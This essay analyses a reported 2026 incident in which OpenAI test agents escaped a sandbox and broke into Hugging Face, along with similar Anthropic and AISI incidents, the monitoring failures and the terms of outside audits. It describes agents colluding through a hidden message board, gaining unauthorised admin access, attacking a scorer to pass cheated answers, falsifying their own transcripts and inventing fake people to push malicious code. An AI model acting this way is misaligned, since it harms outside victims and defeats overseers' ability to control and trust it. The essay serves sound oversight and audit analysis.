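Account bans, filters and well-guarded weights limit what outsiders can do with a closed model, but not what the model does while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out a week after the break-in had ended.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that apply to its customers. Tens of thousands of agents took part, each a copy of a model working on one task. The agents that attacked another company did so without being told to. About 95 per cent of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest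 were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The first signs came two months earlier, during training. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI described how, on 12 May, an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a file it was missing. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet use at about that time, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account also dated 26 August.

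On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents had gained administrator rights on that server the day before.

The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. This time responders discovered the administrator access, took the server offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. But other responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen agents leaving messages in May.

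So the failure was hidden from most of OpenAI as well as from the public. OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter account, it accepts slightly more blame, saying that they "should have".

OpenAI already had automated monitors that check a model's chain of thought for bad behaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may make the monitors look a little better than they are, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve how well they spot this behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is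 false.

### How the victim found out first

The intrusion lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also copied four private collections of the company's code. Hugging Face's own systems detected the break-in. The company cut off the intruders, informed law enforcement and told the public on 16 July.

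By then Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. It suggested that the system used either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The model mainly responsible turned out to be a closed one that no customer had ever used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. A security alert about those systems led to an investigation on 19 July, and the next day responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored with an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face about the passwords, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced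 its involvement on 21 July.

Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that we were lucky to learn of the incident, partly because Hugging Face went public and OpenAI probably felt forced to follow. This is only partly convincing. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring, and the stored passwords would have pointed to Hugging Face even if it had said nothing. But the alert was about OpenAI's systems, so if the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice what they had done elsewhere. We also can't know whether OpenAI would have told the public about the attack if nobody else had.

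Linch wants outside auditors to monitor the models that companies use internally, and wants the law to require logs of untested models. These measures could reveal failures that a developer would otherwise not know to report.

Even after 21 July, outsiders learned the details slowly. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs CSET, as saying that the company should share far more. On 29 July Hugging Face published a 23-page technical report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier announcement, according to Fortune (2026). Other information leaked through people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that an agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems with instructions for escaping the company's controls. One of them said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, according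 to the Reuters story, which is quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Reuters couldn't establish whether any of this was connected with the attack.

OpenAI published its full report more than five weeks after admitting involvement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it less technical than the report from Hugging Face, the victim. Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's 37 pages were almost all text and left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

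### An outside investigation on agreed terms

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two researchers came from METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do on their own, and a third came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. It describes the terms of the investigation in detail, so we can judge how much an investigation of this kind can verify.

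The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

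OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The researchers weren't to assess how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, how well OpenAI had investigated or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. For instance, it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

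In late July METR had published a standard for investigating such incidents, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigation at OpenAI met only part of that standard.

| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
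| Complete records of what the agents did | Nearly complete for 7 to 13 July, but only on the third visit |
| To interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| To judge whether the developer's fixes address the causes | Outside the agreed scope |

At first the researchers had about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, and also the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the visit.

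On the second visit, they checked how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts. They randomly sampled messages from the board, picked out the 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could find the agents behind only three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

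For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. It chose them with a simple search that the researchers could check themselves. When the researchers repeated their test with 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent in the set.

If the investigation had ended after two days, as originally planned, it would have missed most of the relevant activity. After the second visit, the researchers were still unsure how well organised the agents had been. They learned from the fuller records that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. They also learned that some agents had put false entries into their own transcripts.

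Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but the investigators found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce those answers. Hiding the answers better therefore wouldn't have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

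The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in their work. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the evidence, but they aren't confident that they would have. They found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the entries they found were all small and easy to spot.

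Another weakness is that METR depends on good relations with the companies it investigates. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this influence, but an investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less need to worry about future invitations.

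Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only a short period. This is the most serious objection to treating the investigation as outside verification, because the investigation didn't cover why warnings from May onwards failed to stop the tests, which is the most important question about hidden failures. OpenAI has answered that question itself. It engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI's account is fairly believable where it is embarrassing, as with the decision of 27 June, but we have to take the company's word that there were no other important warnings.

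### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

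Anthropic's incidents had a more mundane cause than OpenAI's. Its instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that provided the test environment. The models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. One obtained several hundred rows of a company's data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

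In September Anthropic published the results of a much larger search, covering 481 million transcripts, which found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all four tests, and describes this as a problem with how developers outsource their testing. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also revised its July explanation, and that the fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a test before its release. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so that break-in probably went unnoticed for at least seven months.

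Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, and it found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look. It looked because OpenAI had disclosed its own case, which OpenAI did after Hugging Face's announcement. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked a real company's systems during testing.

An outside tester had a similar failure. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models in late July. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to press for its approval. The project's human maintainer rejected the code.

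AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so they did not have to escape from a sandbox. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

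Both Anthropic and AISI plan to have METR review their incidents. Anthropic's proposed terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI, since they include all the transcripts and the ability to query the models involved.

These incidents were unusual mainly because they affected outsiders. In May, before any of them became public, METR had already documented 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The cases came from work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and included sandbox escapes and made-up results.

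### Would open weights have helped?

The incident supports the July letter's warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The letter doesn't mention the incident, although it was published three days after OpenAI's announcement. Keeping the weights private did not contain the models. Hugging Face detected the damage before OpenAI did, but couldn't tell where the attack had come from. Anthropic's cases fit the warning better, since neither the company nor the victims it reached had noticed anything.

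But publishing weights would not have exposed any of this earlier. The main model involved at OpenAI was an unreleased prototype, and an open-weight developer's internal tests are just as hidden. Meta has published the weights of many Llama models, but outsiders still depended on Meta to tell them about its incident.

Published weights can help researchers study a failure afterwards by letting them give the model the same sort of impossible task and see how often it tries to break out. This would have been useful at OpenAI, where 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such an experiment on the main model, but OpenAI could have made it possible without a public release by letting them run the model on a secure server.

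Closed weights also made it easier to respond. OpenAI shut down the research model and related models and moved their weights into restricted storage, though it found one more version still running on 29 July, after reporting that all of them were shut down. It had also kept the transcripts that let Wijk and colleagues reconstruct what the agents did. A criminal running a downloaded model would have been unlikely to share records of its reasoning.

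OpenAI's later experiments suggest that a host's safeguards can also prevent such failures. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Those figures are preliminary and come from OpenAI, and METR's remit didn't include checking how well the safeguards work. Such protections work only if the developer leaves them on, which OpenAI didn't do in this test.

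The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts more escapes, because models are improving much faster than computer security and reliable containment will probably take years to build. OpenAI thinks open-weight models will soon be able to do what its agents did. Once they can, anyone with enough computing power will be able to run the same kind of test and make the same mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all have security staff and keep detailed records, yet each lost control of a test. A small company that gives a downloaded model an impossible task and an internet connection may have nobody monitoring it and no logs to search if a victim contacts the company.

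## What outside researchers can check without the weights

METR and Redwood could reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did in July because OpenAI gave them access to some of its records. Most people who study closed models have only the black-box access that any customer has, which is enough to settle some safety questions but not others.

### What each kind of access can establish

A researcher with black-box access can prove that a model is able to do something. If a hosted model writes working ransomware for a tester once, the claim that it never does so is false, even if the tester doesn't know how the model works inside. But no number of refusals proves that a model is safe. After 10,000 failed attempts, a differently worded one might succeed. A model that can tell tests from real use may also behave well only during tests.

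Researchers with white-box access, who can see and change a model's internal activity, can investigate whether it behaves differently in tests. If a developer claims that it doesn't, researchers can look for a pattern of activity that appears mainly during tests, suppress it and run the tests again. If the model then starts cutting corners, the claim is probably wrong. Other claims are hard to check even with the weights. When a model scores 90 per cent on a medical exam, researchers can rarely tell from the weights whether the questions were in its training data.

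Someone with access to the training records could search them for the exam questions and for signs of sabotage. The *International AI Safety Report* noted in November 2025 that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model produce harmful answers to particular prompts. A researcher who has only the weights might never try those prompts. But training records don't show what customers do with the finished model. To find that out, a researcher needs the host's logs, or at least statistics based on them.

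Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should see a model's internals and the developer's documents about how it built and tested the model.

### Repeating experiments on closed models

Scientists in many fields now run experiments on closed models. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, James Michaelov and colleagues argue that most such experiments can't support reliable general conclusions.

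The host may change the model between experiments. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions. Hosts don't always announce changes, and they eventually withdraw old versions. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 are gone, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. If someone reports a jailbreak in March and it no longer works in June, the host may have fixed it, which is good for users, but other researchers can no longer check the original report.

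A closed service can also include parts that outside researchers can't see, such as extra instructions, web search or a calculator. If one service is better at arithmetic than another, the reason may be only that it has a calculator. Similarly, if a service refuses to help with a dangerous virus, the refusal may come from its extra instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether a thief who copied the weights would get the same refusal.

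Text answers also leave out information that researchers need, such as how confident the model was. A doctor using a model for diagnosis would want to know this. Researchers usually estimate confidence from the probabilities the model gives to different answers, but few hosts reveal any of them. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, but the number it writes may not match those probabilities.

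Michaelov and colleagues still accept closed models for some work. A single success shows that a task is possible, and a mathematical proof is valid no matter which system produced it. A study of how chatbots affect people should use the chatbots people talk to. Researchers could in principle also measure and compare closed models, but only if hosts kept versions fixed and revealed much more about the hidden parts. To study a model's internal workings, researchers need white-box access. Open weights are enough to measure and compare models and to answer many questions about their workings, though tracing where a behaviour came from may also require the training data.

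This standard is stricter than some safety questions need. A hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know what the whole service will do, including its filters, and a test of the weights alone could mislead it. Michaelov and colleagues agree that researchers could study closed services as complete products if the versions stayed fixed. A host could therefore fix much of the problem without publishing weights, by keeping dated versions available for a few years and announcing every change to the surrounding system. Michaelov and colleagues know of no host that offers the choice of an exact version, lasting access to it, and assurances that both can be trusted.

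### What open and closed developers disclose

Developers can also help outsiders by publishing more information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclosed, such as the size of the training data or the results of risk tests. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. But 55 of the 100 criteria were new and some of the old ones had become stricter, so the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became.

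The five developers whose main model had open weights averaged 50 points, and the eight closed developers averaged 35. The open average depends heavily on IBM, which scored 95, and AI21 Labs, which scored 66, neither of which makes frontier models. The median score was 32 for open developers and 37 for closed ones. Among the best-known developers, the closed ones scored higher.

| Developer | Main model | Total score | Basic facts about the model | Properties of the training data | Risks | Usage data | Monitoring after release |
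|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 43% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | Open weights | 32 | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | Open weights | 31 | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Alibaba | Open weights | 26 | 75% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three open developers disclosed much more about the model itself, such as its size and design. They disclosed only slightly more about their training data and earned no points for disclosing how people used their models. Anthropic and OpenAI did much better on risks and monitoring. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a good score came from the model having already seen the questions.

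The index is a limited guide to safety. It covers each company's main model as of May 2025, and it counts what a company discloses without checking whether it is true. It also omits several companies that matter to this dispute. Wan and colleagues invited Zhipu, now Z.ai, and got no reply. Microsoft and Nvidia, which later led the July letter on the benefits of openness, declined to take part.

People who favour closed models can fairly reply that open weights leave a lot hidden. The Next Web reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In such a framework, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At least 12 companies had published one by late 2025. Outsiders could test GLM-5.2, and SaferAI and CAISI did, but they had no framework showing what result, if any, would have made Z.ai withhold the weights. Z.ai has since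 helped write a risk framework for open-weight models, which it published with Concordia AI.

Open weights don't show how people use a model either, because the developer can't observe the downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can't ensure that text or images from those copies are marked as AI-generated, because users can remove the mark.

### The access outsiders get now

Government institutes have some of the best access to closed models. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI have their own testers, but developers largely decide whether those testers can examine a model before its release. The White House review, for example, is voluntary. Testers may get access that customers don't have, such as to the unfiltered American models in the comparison with Kimi K3.

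AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which is among the most useful results of outside testing. But its report didn't name the two systems whose biology safeguards it compared, so customers couldn't use the comparison to choose between them. A developer's agreement with an institute determines what it can ask the institute to leave out, and the public usually can't read that agreement.

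Companies can also hire outside testers, but in the 2025 index only five of the 13 companies named the ones they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only four had both tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

METR's terms have varied between reviews. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, and the companies told it how their staff used and monitored AI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and the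 break-in at Hugging Face in July made the warning look reasonable.

METR did not need the four companies' approval to release the public report, though it sometimes had under earlier arrangements. But the companies could approve or redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without public notice before approving its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to stay on good terms with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

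In October, three METR researchers reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under weaker terms. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the researchers didn't change their conclusions. They could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning made sense, but they couldn't independently check the facts behind it.

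By then Anthropic had promised outsiders more access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets METR's researchers into the company's internal systems for safety reviews. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger of AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic provided extensive non-public data for the review. The company could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material was important.

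METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's 15 July models was low, but said publicly that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That disagreement is good evidence that the review was more than a formality. However, the review came almost four months after 15 July, too late to affect how Anthropic used those models in the summer.

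Bug bounties are open to a wider group. Researchers volunteer, but the company decides which flaws count and often when they may publish. It may never announce the flaws it pays for, so the public can't easily judge how well a bounty works. Wan and colleagues credited OpenAI with describing its bounty for AI flaws in detail, but found that Anthropic hadn't disclosed key terms of its own. Unclear rules can lead to serious disputes, such as Cathedral's with Anthropic in October over whether an intrusion had broken the rules.

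A researcher who tries to jailbreak a hosted model without an invitation may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. Some researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a promise from the company not to punish research done in good faith. They then wouldn't have to be selected by the company or let it edit their results, though it might still dispute what counts as good faith. The transparency index measures whether companies disclose their policy on legal action, but a disclosed policy may still give researchers little protection. Someone testing a downloaded model faces much less risk, since they have no account to lose.

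### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviews also depend on employees willing to talk to reviewers. In early October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collects the first reports. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. It didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

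The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

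OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It gave no further details.

We can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control sensitive information, since spies and competitors want it, and a researcher can mishandle a document while trying to make AI safer. But a company can also use confidentiality to keep embarrassing facts from an evaluator. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, with whom, and what OpenAI's rules allowed.

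The dismissals could affect outside reviews even if OpenAI was justified. The three researchers fear that the company's communication about them has discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who isn't sure what they're allowed to say may answer only the exact question an evaluator asks, and not mention a server log the evaluator didn't know existed. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators, without revealing the information in dispute. Giving evaluators a written right to interview staff without a manager present would also help.

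### Whether vetted auditors could replace public weights

No outsider can learn everything relevant to safety by downloading a model. The table compares what people can see under different arrangements. The "deep access" row describes a possible arrangement that goes further than METR's early 2026 pilot.

| Who is looking | Weights | Internal activity | Training data | Use and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
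| Customer of a closed model | No | No | No | Only their own use |
| Government institute testing a closed model | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| METR in its early 2026 pilot | Could run the models | Raw chains of thought | Not on its published list of access | What the companies told it about internal use |
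| Vetted auditor with deep access | Could work with them on the developer's servers | Yes | Could search it | Could examine samples of the logs |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | No | Only their own use |
| Anyone who downloads a model released with its data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only their own use |
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use on its own servers, though it may miss misuse |
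| Developer of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use on its own servers, but not of downloaded copies |

An auditor with deep access could therefore see more than the public learns from open weights, especially about what happens inside a company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks developers to help answer three questions: what their internal incidents reveal and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment; whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught; and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Nobody could answer these just by downloading a published model. An auditor could also examine a model before its release, while the developer can still delay it.

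Letting outside researchers study a closed model's internals without giving them the weights looks technically manageable. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric already gives researchers free access over the internet to the internal states of widely used open models, so they don't have to run the models on their own machines. A closed developer could build a similar service for approved researchers, much as Toby Shevlane suggested in 2022. The service would have to limit the data researchers could take away, because enough of a model's output probabilities could be used for distillation.

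The main loss would be in the number and variety of people looking for faults. Suppose that 200 university groups download a model, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of finding a certain fault. The chance that at least one group finds it is 98 per cent. With five audit teams, each also having a 2 per cent chance, it would be only about 10 per cent. If access to the training records and logs raised each team's chance to 30 per cent, the chance that at least one team finds the fault would rise to 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few auditors could come close to matching a large group if they could see much more than the group can.

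Auditors would do less well at finding faults that nobody thought to look for. A group that works on a language with few speakers, or on how models talk to teenagers, may notice something that five teams of security specialists would miss. Other scientists couldn't repeat the auditors' experiments unless they got access too. A developer could partly solve these problems by reserving some auditing places for researchers chosen by lottery or by a public research funder, and by keeping the model they studied available to others who want to check the work.

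Who controls the arrangement matters even more. A university group that has downloaded a model doesn't need the developer's permission to publish an unwelcome result, and the developer can't take the model back. METR's access, by contrast, depends on companies' consent. For vetted access to provide most of the benefit of open weights, someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditors. Those auditors would need the right to see the relevant records and publish their conclusions, with redactions only for material such as security details and personal data. None of the arrangements with METR fully meets these conditions, though the November review came closer than the one in October.

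Every auditor with employee-level access is another person who could leak something or lose a password. This risk matters for companies whose security is already too weak to keep out a capable state, and it is a reason to let auditors work with the weights without being able to copy them. It matters less for a developer that plans to publish its weights, since much of what a thief could take will soon be public. Open-weight developers therefore have less reason to refuse auditors, who could check the training data, internal incidents and unreleased models that outsiders can't examine from the published weights.
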